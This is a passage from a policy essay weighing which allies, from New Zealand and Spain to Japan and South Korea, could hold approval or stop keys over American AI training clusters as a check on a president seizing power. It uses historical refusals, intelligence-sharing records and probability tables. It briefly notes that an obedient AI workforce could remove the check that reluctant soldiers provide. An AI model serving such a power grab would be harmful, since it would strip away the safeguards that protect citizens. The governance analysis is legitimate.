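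Canada has held out longer against Washington over war than over trade. In 2003 Jean Chrétien refused to join the invasion of Iraq, and in 2005 Paul Martin declined to take part in American missile defence. Washington was annoyed both times but did little. Refusing to sign for an AI cluster would carry as much political weight as the Iraq decision, but a president could respond with tariffs, which Canadian governments have found much harder to withstand.

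The United States can also apply pressure by sharing less intelligence, which would not require expelling an ally from the Five Eyes. In February 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Peter Navarro, a White House adviser, was pushing to expel Canada from the group. Navarro denied it and said that the United States would never jeopardise its security with allies like Canada. No public evidence suggests that Washington reduced what it shared.

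The dispute also makes Canada a riskier keyholder for the United States. During a trade war, Canada might delay a legitimate model to win tariff relief, and American officials would suspect this even when its objection was sincere. Canada should therefore hold a key only in a group large enough that one refusal cannot stop a run.

### New Zealand's forty-year refusal

David Lange's Labour government won office in New Zealand in July 1984 on a promise to keep nuclear weapons and nuclear-powered ships out of its ports. Early the next year the United States asked to send the destroyer USS *Buchanan*, which was conventionally powered but could carry nuclear weapons. Washington would neither confirm nor deny that it was carrying any, so Lange's government turned it away. Fraser had persuaded the Americans to relax the same policy for the B-52s four years earlier, but they would not relax it for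 a government whose example other allies might follow.

The United States cancelled military exercises with New Zealand and cut off much of the intelligence it had been sending. In August 1986 it suspended its promise to defend New Zealand under ANZUS, the 1951 security treaty that also includes Australia. New Zealand's ministers lost their easy access to senior American officials, and for decades its warships could not dock at US naval bases. The United States has not done this to any other ally on MacAskill's list.

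Parliament passed the ban into law in 1987. The National Party had opposed it but accepted it in 1990, shortly before returning to power, and later governments of both parties have kept it. The ban will also apply to Australia's future submarines. Relations with Washington slowly recovered despite the ban. According to a leaked American cable, intelligence sharing fully resumed in August 2009, and American naval bases reopened to New Zealand ships a few years later.

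New Zealand also kept important ties with its allies. It remained in the Five Eyes, and in 1989 it opened a new station at Waihopai to intercept satellite communications for the partnership. Its alliance with Australia survived. In March 2026 the Australian Department of Defence published a joint statement by the two countries' defence ministers on putting that alliance into practice. Most importantly, the United States did not impose trade sanctions on New Zealand.

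The dispute with France in the same years suggests how much that mattered. In July 1985 French agents sank the Greenpeace ship *Rainbow Warrior* in Auckland harbour, killing a photographer. New Zealand convicted two of them of manslaughter and sentenced them to ten years. France obstructed some imports from New Zealand, which worried more about French influence over the European market for its butter. Under a 1986 settlement, New Zealand handed the agents over to serve three years on a French military base in the Pacific, and France apologised, paid compensation and promised not to oppose the butter trade. France sent both agents home early. New Zealand gave up its alliance with the United States rather than change its policy, but it compromised with France once its exports were at risk.

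New Zealand's 1987 nuclear-free law is a useful model for a key because it does not require the United States to disclose what a ship is carrying. The prime minister may let a foreign warship in only if satisfied, on the information and advice available, that it has no nuclear weapons aboard, so a ship stays out if the information is inadequate. In 2016 Prime Minister John Key was satisfied about the destroyer USS *Sampson*, which became the first American warship to visit in more than thirty years. The United States did not have to abandon its policy of neither confirming nor denying whether its ships carry nuclear weapons.

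The treaty conditions suggested for Britain could work the same way, with refusal as the default. If a president refused to explain himself, the minister would then withhold the signature without having to accuse him of anything.

The comparison is limited because New Zealand was far from any likely war and the US Navy could use Australian ports instead. The refusal therefore harmed Washington more by setting a precedent than by reducing its military capability. If New Zealand's signature were essential to running America's strongest AI, US pressure would be much heavier and would probably include trade.

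New Zealand would also find it harder to judge a model. It is outside AUKUS and, unlike Britain, has no large government institute for testing AI, so its officials would rely on British or Australian findings. Its Parliament has one chamber and its courts cannot strike down laws, but proportional representation provides some protection. Since 1996, a party has won a majority on its own only once, in 2020, so a prime minister usually needs a coalition partner's consent to change the law.

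### AUKUS or all four

An AUKUS arrangement would give keys only to Britain and Australia. Both can already receive classified American defence technology without a licence, and fewer officials would see the details of each run than in a larger group. The partnership also has political momentum. In the UK government's *AUKUS Defence Ministers' Meeting Trilateral Joint Statement* (2025), the three countries promised to move "full steam ahead", and in its *AUKUS Defence Ministerial Joint Statement* (2026) they announced their first "signature project". Sofi, however, endorses a 2025 assessment that the strand of AUKUS covering AI had changed regulations without delivering any military capability.

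If only two allies hold keys, Washington can require one allied signature, which makes abuse easier, or both, which makes obstruction easier. Britain and Australia are also vulnerable to the same kind of threat, since Britain's nuclear missiles and Australia's future submarines depend on the US Navy.

Adding the other two Five Eyes members would allow a rule between those extremes. Suppose a run needs signatures from the US and any three of the four allies, and each ally again has an independent one in ten chance of deciding wrongly.

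| Rule, in addition to the American signature | Chance that an abusive run goes ahead | Chance that a legitimate run fails |
|---|---|---|
| Either Britain or Australia | 19% | 1% |
| Both Britain and Australia | 1% | 19% |
| Any three of the four Five Eyes allies | 0.4% | 5.2% |

Requiring any three of the four allies does better on each count than requiring both AUKUS allies. The figures make it look better than it is, because the four governments are not independent. All rely on American intelligence, and one threat to cut it off could put pressure on all of them. But the president would still need Canada or New Zealand if Britain and Australia both gave way, and Canada alone could not hold up a legitimate run over a dispute about steel.

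## NATO members

Most continental European governments see less American intelligence than the Five Eyes allies do, and would lose less if the US stopped sharing it. A "NATO key" could mean a single key that the alliance decides collectively how to use, or separate keys held by a few of its members.

### One key for the whole alliance

NATO decides by consensus. Its governing body, the North Atlantic Council, does not vote and acts only when all 32 members accept a proposal. The secretary general often circulates a draft that takes effect unless a government objects before a deadline. Any member, including the United States, can block any decision.

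If NATO held an approval key, each licence would need the consent of 31 allies as well as Washington's. That would make an abusive run almost impossible, but it would stop most legitimate ones too. If each ally independently had a one in ten chance of wrongly refusing, the rate assumed earlier for the Five Eyes allies, 96 per cent of legitimate runs would fail. If the chance were one in a hundred, 27 per cent would still fail.

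A stop key would have the opposite fault. If the council had to agree to shut a cluster down, the American representative could block the shutdown by objecting. Excluding the United States from the decision would help little, because the president would need only one friendly government among the other 31 to object.

A treaty could replace consensus with a threshold, such as 20 of the 31 allies, but that would in effect create a new organisation with NATO's membership list. NATO's existing leadership posts would not suit the job. Its top military commander in Europe has been an American since 1951, and that officer also commands US forces there and answers to the president. Secretary General Mark Rutte spent the spring of 2026 trying to calm Trump's anger at allies over the war with Iran. The Irish Times (2026) reported that Rutte told Trump in April that the Europeans were "doing everything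 the United States is asking". A senior alliance diplomat told the paper that the disputed bases in Europe were there "for the US military to use".

The alliance has also found ways around members who object. In February 2003 France, Germany and Belgium blocked American-backed plans to defend Turkey during the coming war in Iraq. NATO ended the deadlock by moving the decision to a committee that did not include France.

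Secrets are harder to keep among so many members. Rainer Rupp, an East German agent, spied inside NATO's headquarters from 1977 until the Berlin Wall fell. Herman Simm, whom an Estonian court convicted in 2009 of passing secrets to Russia, had run the office that protected NATO's classified documents in Estonia. Britain and the United States have also had serious spies, so these cases do not show that continental Europeans are less trustworthy. But giving the whole alliance a key would expose the details of an American training run to 31 more governments.

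### Turkey and Hungary

Turkey and Hungary have both shown that a government can get arms deals in return for its consent. Sweden applied to join NATO in May 2022, and every member had to ratify its entry. Turkey held out until January 2024, and within days the State Department approved a $23 billion sale of F-16 fighters to it. Hungary held out for another month and agreed to buy four Swedish fighters three days before its parliament voted to ratify.

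Turkey would do badly on secrecy and democracy as well. The United States removed it from the F-35 fighter programme in 2019 because it had bought a Russian air-defence system that American officials feared would gather data on the aircraft. In March 2025 a court jailed Ekrem İmamoğlu, the mayor of Istanbul and the strongest rival of President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, on the day his party chose him as its presidential candidate. But Turkey has a record of independence. In 2003 it refused to let American troops invade Iraq from its territory, though it allowed overflights (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

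Hungary is harder to judge because its government has changed. Viktor Orbán won two-thirds of the seats in 2010 with 53 per cent of the vote, and his party used that majority to write a new constitution and election law. He also became Trump's closest friend among EU leaders. In April 2026, after sixteen years in office, he lost an election to Péter Magyar's Tisza party.

Hungary might therefore be a reasonable keyholder now, but it would have been a bad one for most of those years. NATO has no procedure for suspending a member, and a treaty on keys would need one that does not require unanimity. In the European Union, where suspending a member's votes requires a unanimous finding by the others, Hungary and Poland protected each other for years.

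### Spain's refusal

The war with Iran tested whether individual NATO members would refuse an American president, and Spain went furthest. American and Spanish forces share two bases in southern Spain, the port and airfield at Rota and the air base at Morón, both of which remain under Spanish command. On 2 March, two days after the first strikes, Foreign Minister José Manuel Albares said that the United States could not use them for strikes not covered by the United Nations Charter, according to OPB's *Trump threatens to cut off trade with Spain* (2026).

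The Americans moved 15 aircraft, including refuelling tankers, out of the two bases (BNN Bloomberg, 2026). On 3 March, sitting beside the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, Trump said he would cut off all trade with Spain. He said of the bases, "We could just fly in and use it", and added, "but we don't have to" (Fortune, 2026).

The next day Prime Minister Pedro Sánchez summed up his position as "No to the war", and the European Commission promised to defend EU interests through its common trade policy. The White House press secretary said that Spain had agreed to cooperate. Spain's defence minister, Margarita Robles, denied it, and WYSU (2026) quoted her as saying that she was still meeting the American ambassador when the statement came. Albares told Spanish radio that the position had not changed "one iota". If the White House claimed an ally's consent to an AI run in the same way, it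 would gain nothing, because the chips would still need a valid signature.

Spain then went further, and by the end of March it had closed its airspace to aircraft taking part in the attacks.

Trump did not carry out his threat to cut off trade with Spain. The Commission negotiates trade agreements for all 27 EU members, and Brussels Signal (2026) found it unclear how a president could lawfully cut off just one. *What The U.S. Military Could Lose If Trump Cuts Off Trade* (Newdick, 2026) reports that trade between the two countries did not change after March. That trade was worth $75 billion in 2025, with a US surplus of $3 billion. At NATO's Ankara summit in July, Trump again asked for all trade to stop and predicted that the Spanish would "come running back". Sánchez said afterwards that he and Trump had a friendly talk about the World Cup.

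The American military presence in Spain has grown since the refusal. In August, *U.S. Expanding B-52 Bomber Capacity At Moron Air Base In Spain* (Altman and Trevithick, 2026) described new American investment at the base that Spain had closed to bombing missions against Iran. *USS John Basilone arrives in Cadiz* (Landeta, 2026) reported that a sixth American destroyer reached Rota in October, completing a deployment agreed before the war. Whether all six will stay may not be settled, since in November *On American destroyers, avoid a self-inflicted wound in Spain* (Montgomery and Bowman, 2026) was still urging the administration to keep them there.

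### How other members decided

On 31 March Irish and Amante (2026) reported that France and Italy had joined Spain in pushing back against American and Israeli operations. Portugal gave limited permission to use its base in the Azores, according to AviationPros' *Europe Hardens Stance Against Trump’s Iran War in Threat to NATO*. Yet officials said that American bombers, drones and ships were operating from bases in France, Italy and Portugal, as well as Britain, Germany and Greece, according to To Vima.

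| Country | What it decided |
|---|---|
| Spain | Refused the use of Rota and Morón, and closed its airspace to aircraft taking part in the attacks |
| Italy | Refused to let aircraft taking part refuel at Sigonella, in Sicily, while other American operations continued from Italian bases |
| Britain | Refused at first, then allowed strikes on missile sites |
| France | Decided on overflights case by case |
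| Portugal | Allowed refuelling and transit at Lajes, but no offensive operations |
| Greece | Allowed American forces to operate from its bases |
| Germany | Set no restrictions on American bases |

Reports disagree about France. DW says that France, like Spain and Italy, did not let American aircraft use its bases or airspace to attack Iran, while To Vima lists it among the countries whose bases supported the war. Both could be true if France allowed support flights but not bombers. Trump accused France of blocking a jet carrying military equipment, and the French presidency replied that its policy had not changed.

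These refusals, like Britain's, restrained Washington very little because its bombers could fly from whichever country agreed. For the same reason, allied keys can restrain it only when a single cluster needs several of them.

Four NATO diplomats told The Irish Times that the refusals had also undermined one of the two arguments European allies have used to keep Trump in the alliance, which is that American bases in Europe help the United States project power elsewhere. Governments in Poland and the Baltic states were especially annoyed. By May the United States was planning a troop reduction that OPB's *Fallout from the Iran war* (2026) described as largely symbolic. The members most afraid of Russia have the strongest reason never to refuse an American president, which counts against Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania as keyholders, even if their institutions are sound.

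### A site the president could seize

Trump was probably right that American forces could have used Rota without permission. They were already on the base, and Spanish soldiers were unlikely to fire on them. But he had other airfields, and taking over a base in an allied country would have made other European hosts wonder whether their consent counted. Rota also depends on Spanish fuel, roads and workers. In 1966 Charles de Gaulle gave American forces about a year to leave their bases in France, and they left, although he had no realistic way to force them out.

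None of this would protect an allied key to a cluster in Texas. A president who sent federal agents into the building would not be violating another country's territory. Since the staff, electricity and water would also be mostly American, the locks on the chips would be the only obstacle.

Spain's experience therefore better supports putting machines in allied countries than giving allies keys to machines in America. Even that support is limited, because Trump could manage without Rota. If half of the project's compute were in Spain, as some of it might be under MacAskill's plan, a president who needed it would be much more tempted to fly in and use it.

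### Germany

Merz placed no limits on American bases. American forces directed attack drones from Ramstein, in south-western Germany, and in April he said he had no plans to restrict them, although parties on the far left and far right wanted him to. Before his March visit to Washington he had said it was no time to "lecture our partners and allies", according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Chatham House's *Sánchez’s principled stand against Trump matters. So does Merz’s silence* (2026) criticised him for looking on while Trump threatened Spain. Germany behaved similarly in 2003, when it opposed the invasion of Iraq but let American and British jets cross its airspace. If a chancellor controlled the German key, Germany would probably approve most of what a US president asked for.

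German law could make it easier for a chancellor to refuse. Merz offered to help secure the Strait of Hormuz only with an international mandate and the approval of the Bundestag, Germany's parliament. He could not waive the second condition, because the Federal Constitutional Court ruled in 1994 that armed deployments need parliament's consent. A treaty could require the same consent before Germany approved a new kind of AI deployment, and a chancellor who wanted to avoid a quarrel could then blame the Bundestag for the refusal.

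Germany's Federal Constitutional Court might also act as a check. In July 2025 it rejected a complaint by Yemenis whose relatives had died in an American drone strike that relied on the US air base at Ramstein. But it held that Germany can have a duty to protect people abroad if there is a sufficient link to Germany and a serious danger of systematic violations of international law. A German official who approved a plainly unlawful AI run might have to defend that decision in court.

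Germany's institutions are among the strongest in Europe. Its constitution forbids amending the principles of democracy and the rule of law. In December 2024 the main parties added the Constitutional Court's structure to the constitution, so that a simple majority could not pack the court. They were guarding against the far-right Alternative for Germany, which came second in the election two months later with 21 per cent of the vote.

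Trust between Germany and the United States over secrets is more mixed. In 2013 *Der Spiegel* reported that the Americans had apparently tapped Angela Merkel's telephone, and in 2014 Berlin expelled the CIA's chief representative, but the two countries' intelligence agencies still cooperate closely. Germany has bargaining power over chips, but only indirectly, because its mirrors and lasers go into machines that a Dutch company sells.

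### The Netherlands and ASML

That company, ASML, is the main reason to consider the Netherlands, because chipmakers cannot produce the leading American AI chips without its extreme ultraviolet machines. Chipmakers print circuits by projecting a pattern onto silicon with light, and finer patterns need shorter wavelengths. ASML's machines fire a laser at droplets of molten tin about 50,000 times a second, and the heated tin gives off light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Air and glass absorb that light, so the machines work in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses.

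The Dutch government decides where ASML may export its chipmaking machines. EU rules require licences to export listed goods with both civilian and military uses, and let member states add goods of their own. Under American pressure, the government has kept ASML from shipping its extreme ultraviolet machines to China, and in September 2023 it began to require licences for some older models.

An EU-wide authorisation lets exporters send most controlled goods to the United States without individual licences. A Dutch minister who wanted to withhold machines would therefore first have to change the export rules, which were not written for use against Washington.

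Dutch ministers also have emergency powers over companies. On 30 September 2025 the economics minister, Vincent Karremans, used the Goods Availability Act of 1952 to give himself the power to block or reverse decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in Nijmegen. China stopped exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, European carmakers ran short of parts, and Karremans suspended his order on 19 November. The Dutch government was willing to act, but it backed down once factories in neighbouring countries were at risk.

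A Dutch embargo on chipmaking machines to the United States would hurt Intel and TSMC's factories in Arizona. But TSMC makes most of the chips for American clusters in Taiwan, and those plants would keep running. To cut off American AI, the Dutch government would have to cut off Taiwan.

Withholding maintenance would hurt chipmakers sooner than withholding deliveries, because they depend on ASML's engineers and spare parts. In 2024 Bloomberg reported that ASML could remotely disable its most advanced machines in Taiwan if China invaded. A Dutch company may therefore already have something close to a stop key over the factories that make American AI chips. Chips already installed in data centres would keep working. Washington could also retaliate, since ASML builds its light sources in San Diego and American export law applies to foreign machines that contain American technology.

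This leverage would do little to stop a coup already under way, but it would be more useful as a deterrent. A president who imposed tariffs because the Dutch government refused to sign would have to worry about Intel's machines.

Dutch officials have started to ask the questions about the United States that a keyholder would need to ask. In October 2025 the heads of the civilian and military intelligence services said they now decided case by case what to share with the United States, according to DutchNews' *Dutch intelligence services now share less information with US* (2025). They linked this to what they called Trump's increasingly autocratic course, including his dismissal of senior officials for disloyalty and his lawsuits against journalists, judges and universities. They said events inside the United States had directly shaped the relationship for the first time. Neither could rule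 out that raw data about Dutch citizens still reached American agencies.

The head of the civilian service, Erik Akerboom, also said that a group of northern European services, among them the Dutch, British, German, French, Polish and Scandinavian ones, were exchanging more information, including raw data. Keyholders in that group could compare their own assessments of events in Washington instead of relying on what the US government told them. But American agencies may respond to Dutch caution by sharing less, which would be a problem because a keyholder needs to see the details of a run.

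The Dutch constitution has an unusual advantage in that judges must disregard an Act of Parliament that conflicts with treaty provisions binding on everyone, although they may not strike one down for breaching the constitution itself. If negotiators wrote such provisions into the treaty on keys, a later government could not escape it simply by passing a new law. No Dutch party comes close to a majority either, as the two largest each won 26 of 150 seats in October 2025.

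### Denmark and the Greenland dispute

Denmark was one of Washington's closest intelligence partners in Europe. In 2021 the Danish broadcaster DR reported that the National Security Agency had used its access to Danish internet cables to spy on European politicians, including Merkel. By the end of 2025 Danish officials saw the partnership differently. The Danish Defence Intelligence Service's *Intelligence Outlook 2025* (2025) deals mainly with Russia and China, but CTV News reported its assessment that the United States "no longer rules out the use of military force, even against allies".

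The officials had Greenland in mind, a self-governing territory of the Danish kingdom. Trump had repeatedly demanded it and had refused to rule out taking it by force. In January 2026 he ruled out force and backed off threatened tariffs as news emerged of a framework deal, which he said gave the United States "total and permanent" access. Reuters' *Trump touts ‘total access’ Greenland deal* (2026) described it as a deal with NATO, whose secretary general had met him in Davos. The deal concerned Danish territory, and Denmark and Greenland then spent months negotiating what it meant.

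The United States, Denmark and Greenland signed an agreement on 22 September. Trump said it gave the United States "permanent control" over Greenland's security, while Denmark and Greenland said they had ceded no sovereignty (The Irish Times, *Greenland and Denmark say US deal does not cede territory's sovereignty*, 2026). American forces may expand their existing base and open two more. The agreement has no end date and would bind an independent Greenland (ABC News, *What to know about the agreement signed by President Trump*, 2026). It also gives the United States a say over sensitive foreign investments (Percival, *Trump secures Greenland military deal*, 2026).

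Denmark kept a right of refusal over further bases. The Danish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Agreement Between the Government of the Kingdom of Denmark* requires the parties to settle the details of any new site by mutual agreement. If a joint committee has not agreed within 90 days, the dispute goes to deputy ministers and then to ministers. The clause provides no further step.

Greenland's parliament approved the security deal with the United States by 16 votes to none, with seven abstentions, and Denmark's parliament approved it by 109 to none on 19 November (ABC News, *Danish lawmakers approve a security deal with Greenland and the US*, 2026). Denmark's foreign minister warned that trust in the United States still needed rebuilding (Bryant, *Danish MPs approve Greenland security pact with US*, 2026).

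Denmark refused to give up territory when a much stronger ally threatened it, which is good evidence of independence, but it ended up granting permanent rights that it cannot change alone. A president who wanted a Danish signature could use the same method, demanding something outrageous and then settling for access with no end date. A treaty on keys should therefore forbid keyholders from granting permanent licences. Greenland will still give the US a way to pressure Denmark that it lacks with Sweden and Finland, so either might make a safer Nordic keyholder, at least while Trump is in office.

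### France

France could refuse Washington more easily than the other three. It builds its own nuclear warheads, missiles and submarines, so no American president can threaten its deterrent as he could threaten Britain's. It has its own spy satellites and Europe's best-known AI developer, Mistral, in which ASML became the largest shareholder in 2025. Mistral's models can't replace the best American ones, but French ministries could fall back on them if Washington cut off access. France also has a long record of refusing Washington. It closed its airspace to American bombers on their way to Libya in 1986, and in 2003 it led the opposition to the invasion of Iraq.

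That independence is also why Washington has shared less with Paris. France is outside the Five Eyes, and it was outside NATO's military command from 1966 to 2009. It still stays out of NATO's Nuclear Planning Group.

In 1989 the political scientist Richard Ullman revealed that from the 1970s American officials had helped French nuclear weapon designers through "negative guidance". The French described what they were trying, and the Americans indicated whether they were on the wrong track, without handing over designs. A similar arrangement might suit AI. French officials could ask American engineers about a training run and sign only if the answers satisfied them, though they would have to trust that the answers were honest.

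Leaving France out could cause a diplomatic rift, as AUKUS did in September 2021, when Australia cancelled a contract for French submarines and France recalled its ambassadors from Canberra and Washington. MacAskill's list of nine omits France, presumably because it is not in Five Eyes and has no firm that chipmakers cannot do without. A scheme that gave keys to Germany and the Netherlands but not to France would divide the European Union and give Paris a reason to build a rival.

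France's weak point as a key holder is the power of its president. Article 16 of the constitution lets the president take exceptional powers in a grave crisis, as de Gaulle did in 1961. A key held by the president would also pass to the winner of the election due in spring 2027. Emmanuel Macron cannot run in that election, and candidates of the far-right National Rally have led many polls for it.

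French surveillance law suggests a safer way to handle a French signature. The prime minister authorises intelligence agencies to spy on people inside France after consulting an independent commission. If the commission objects and the prime minister still wants to proceed, France's highest administrative court must rule within 24 hours, and the surveillance normally cannot begin until it does. The same procedure could apply to compute runs, with the court deciding on any run the commission objected to.

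## Japan and South Korea

Japan and South Korea are less able to refuse Washington than France, which needs little from it. They need American troops and the threat of American nuclear weapons to deter China, North Korea and Russia, all of which are nuclear-armed. But American AI companies need Japanese materials and machines and South Korean memory chips. MacAskill, Belfield and Aschenbrenner all include both countries in their coalitions, largely for that reason. Leicht left both out of his core group because they depend on Washington for their security.

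### What American AI buys from them

An AI processor can calculate faster than ordinary memory can supply it with data. Manufacturers therefore stack thin memory chips, run thousands of tiny wires vertically through the stack and mount it beside the processor. This is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a specialised form of DRAM, the working memory in every computer. The main AI processors from Nvidia and its rivals cannot work without HBM, and three companies make almost all of it: SK hynix and Samsung of South Korea, and Micron of the United States.

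Japan's strength is in chipmaking materials and equipment. Shin-Etsu and Sumco are the largest makers of silicon wafers, the polished discs on which factories build chips. Other Japanese firms lead in photoresists, the light-sensitive coatings on which ASML's machines print chip patterns. Tokyo Electron makes almost all the equipment that applies and develops those coatings for extreme ultraviolet lithography.

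| Product | Share of world sales | Main alternative |
|---|---|---|
| High-bandwidth memory, second quarter of 2026 | SK hynix 50%, Samsung 33% | Micron, 18% |
| All DRAM, third quarter of 2026 | Samsung 37.8%, SK hynix 28.7% | Micron, 20.6% |
| Silicon wafers | Shin-Etsu 29.4%, Sumco 21.9% | Taiwanese, German and South Korean makers |
| Chipmaking equipment | Japanese firms, 29% | American and Dutch makers |

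The HBM figures come from Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026), and the figures for all DRAM come from Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026). The Japanese figures come from *Who controls compute supply chains*, an Effective Altruism Forum essay whose author disclaims expertise but relies mostly on a think tank's analysis.

Memory is very scarce. DRAM revenue in the third quarter was nearly five times that of a year earlier, although shipments grew by only about 4 per cent, according to Counterpoint figures in 凤凰网's *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%* (2026), a Chinese news report. Counterpoint's analysts say customers now compete to secure supplies instead of haggling over price, and they expect most of the new factories to start production only in 2028. Until then, buyers could not replace South Korean memory at any price.

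Japan's position may weaken sooner. *China's chip material makers riding the AI boom close in on Japan* (Chen, 2026) describes Chinese firms investing heavily in advanced materials. These firms have further to go at the leading edge. *Japan's materials grip strengthens in 2 nanometre era* (Digital Today) cites an assessment that even TSMC could not run its factories without Shin-Etsu and JSR, a Japanese photoresist maker.

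### Japan's secrecy laws and its breaches

Neither country belongs to the Five Eyes. In 2021 a US House committee asked for a report on the benefits and risks of admitting them, along with India and Germany, but no invitation followed.

American officials long hesitated to trust Japan with secrets because its laws on leaks were weak. An ordinary civil servant who leaked a secret risked a year in prison. In 2007 investigators found that Japanese sailors had been passing around data on Aegis, the American naval missile-defence system. In December 2013 Japan's parliament passed the Act on the Protection of Specially Designated Secrets despite large street protests. The law lets ministers classify information about defence, diplomacy, espionage and terrorism, requires background checks for those who handle it, and punishes leaks with up to ten years in prison.

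Almost everyone who obtained a clearance under that law was an official. A second law, in force since 16 May 2025, extends clearances to company employees who handle sensitive economic information, such as weaknesses in power grids and supply chains. This matters for a keyholder because training run details are mostly company secrets, and Japan would probably need engineers from private firms to interpret them.

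Japan has had more trouble protecting its networks. In August 2023 the *Washington Post* reported that Chinese military hackers had got deep into Japan's classified defence systems, where the National Security Agency discovered them in 2020. The agency's director and a White House official flew to Tokyo to warn the government. Japan said it could not confirm that any information had leaked. In 2024, after finding that sailors without clearances had been handling designated secrets, the defence ministry disciplined more than 200 people for various offences, and the head of the navy resigned.

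Hackers who broke into a keyholder's files could learn about a training run. If they stole its private signing key, they could also sign in its place until someone noticed. China would have little reason to approve American runs, but an American president might well want a Japanese signature and could direct the National Security Agency to steal the key. In 2015 WikiLeaks published documents listing Japanese ministries and companies among the agency's targets. Japan, like every other keyholder, would have to keep its key on a device that never connects to a network.

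Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi, who took office in October 2025, wants to rebuild the intelligence services. Her party's coalition agreement from that month calls for upgrading the Cabinet Intelligence and Research Office, a small coordinating body, into a national intelligence bureau in 2026. Ministries have tended not to share what they know, so a stronger central body could help Japan's keyholder, who would need to know what the diplomats, police and armed forces had heard about events in Washington.

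Japan would also need people who can assess a model. Its AI Safety Institute, launched in 2024, mainly gathers information and has no regulatory powers. According to *Who controls compute supply chains*, one supplementary budget gave AI $2.1 billion, about $7 million of it to address AI risks. Japan could use British findings, as New Zealand would have to, but it could easily afford to fund its own.

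### South Korea's secrets and the SK Telecom affair

South Korea's armed forces work more closely with America's than Japan's do. South Korea and the United States have had an agreement on protecting each other's military secrets since 1987, and they run a Combined Forces Command led by an American general with a Korean deputy. In 2016 Seoul signed a similar agreement with Tokyo, mainly to share information about North Korean missiles. These arrangements concern a common enemy, and this kind of cooperation does not require access to American computing.

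In January 2025, the Biden administration's Department of Energy put South Korea in the lowest category of its list of "sensitive" countries. The listing became public in March and took effect on 15 April. It requires extra checks before South Koreans visit the department's laboratories or work with them. Many South Koreans blamed talk in Seoul of building nuclear weapons, but American officials said the reason was the mishandling of sensitive information. The department's inspector general had earlier reported that a laboratory contractor tried to board a flight to South Korea with restricted reactor-design software. The department chose Japan as the first foreign partner in its Genesis Mission.

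A South Korean telecom operator also played a part in the June 2026 withdrawal of Anthropic's models, according to two unnamed American officials cited by the *Washington Post*. Asia Business Daily's *Three Major Telecom Operators Deny Involvement in Anthropic AI Export Ban* relays the account. Anthropic had asked the government to approve 111 organisations for early access to Mythos, then added 50 more without promptly telling the government. When the White House checked the additions, it found the operator, which it suspected of links with China.

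WIRED later identified the operator as SK Telecom, the country's largest mobile carrier. According to The Decoder's summary of the WIRED report, *Alleged China ties at SK Telecom alarmed US officials*, the White House told Anthropic to cut the company off, Anthropic did so at once, and officials lost their remaining confidence when Amazon warned about Fable 5 soon afterwards. James (2026), in *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier*, dates the cut-off to a few days before the order covering all foreigners.

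SK Telecom said there was no basis for linking it with China, and no official has published evidence of a link. The only specific tie The Decoder mentions is a stake in a Chinese state carrier that SK Group, the conglomerate that includes SK Telecom, held until 2009. SK Group still does a lot of business in China. The claim that officials were alarmed has reasonable support, but their suspicion remains unproven.

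The episode still counts against South Korea as a keyholder, because an official in Washington who distrusts the country's biggest carrier will hesitate to brief the South Korean government on a secret training run. But the carrier's parent, SK Group, also includes SK hynix, which makes half the memory in American AI systems. The White House was willing to depend on SK hynix while shutting out the carrier.

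### The martial law crisis

Yoon Suk Yeol, a conservative former prosecutor, won South Korea's presidency in 2022 by less than one percentage point. His opponents controlled the National Assembly and blocked his bills, cut his budget and impeached his officials. At about 10.30 p.m. on 3 December 2024 he went on television and declared martial law, saying he had to protect the country from "anti-state forces". A military decree banned all political activity, including the Assembly's, and put the media under military control.

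Soldiers landed by helicopter at the Assembly, while others went to the offices of the election commission. Police blocked the gates, so members climbed the fence, and their staff piled furniture against the doors. South Korea's constitution requires a president to lift martial law if a majority of all Assembly members demands it. At about 1 a.m., the 190 of 300 members who had got into the chamber voted unanimously to end martial law, including 18 from Yoon's own party. He lifted it at about 4.30 a.m., six hours after his announcement.

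The legal process took much longer. A first attempt to impeach Yoon failed on 7 December because most of his party walked out, and a second succeeded a week later by 204 votes to 85. His bodyguards stopped investigators from arresting him on 3 January 2025. The investigators returned with thousands of police on 15 January and arrested him, and four days later his supporters broke into a Seoul courthouse. On 4 April all eight judges of the Constitutional Court voted to remove him. Lee Jae-myung, who had led the opposition, won the election on 3 June with turnout of almost 80 per cent. In February 2026 a court in Seoul sentenced Yoon to life in prison for leading an insurrection.

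Yoon's declaration of martial law could seem to disqualify South Korea. A keyholder is supposed to restrain a president who tries to seize power by force, and South Korea had elected one. It had also had military coups in 1961 and 1979 to 1980, within the lifetime of many voters. Yoon's plan came close to working. If the soldiers had reached the chamber a little sooner, the Assembly might not have had the majority it needed to vote down martial law.

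In South Korea's favour, almost every institution that could have given way to the attempted seizure of power did its job within the rules. Members of the president's own party voted against him, and judges appointed by different presidents reached the same verdict. Few democracies have faced anything similar, and the others may simply be untested. South Koreans also now know much better than most people what such an attempt looks like, which would help an official who had to recognise one in Washington.

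On balance, the crisis strengthens the case for giving South Korea a key but weakens the case for letting its president hold it. Had the president held the key, Yoon would have controlled it on the night of 3 December and for eleven days afterward, until impeachment suspended his powers. It would then have passed to the prime minister, and to the finance minister when the Assembly impeached the prime minister too. It would have returned to the prime minister when the Constitutional Court reinstated him, then gone to the education minister when the prime minister resigned to run for president, and then to the new president, Lee Jae-myung. The key would have changed hands five times in less than six months. A treaty could instead place the key in an independent office and suspend it automatically whenever a president declares martial law.

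South Korea's Constitutional Court said in its judgment that the Assembly could act quickly because citizens resisted and soldiers and police carried out their orders passively. Forethought's researchers expect an obedient AI workforce to remove the check provided by soldiers who carry out orders reluctantly, which should worry anyone who hopes to rely on the same defences elsewhere.

South Korean democracy has other weaknesses. Lee's party now holds both the presidency and the Assembly. After the Supreme Court revived a criminal case against him in May 2025, the party pushed to enlarge the court, a legal change that could weaken it without the use of force.

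### Japan without a crisis

Since the Second World War, Japan has had nothing like South Korea's martial law declaration of 3 December 2024. The Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) has led the government for all but about four years since 1955. It has done so without rigging elections, and it has left office when it lost. Rival factions within the party have provided much of the check on leaders that opposition parties provide elsewhere, and they have often removed prime ministers after a year or two.

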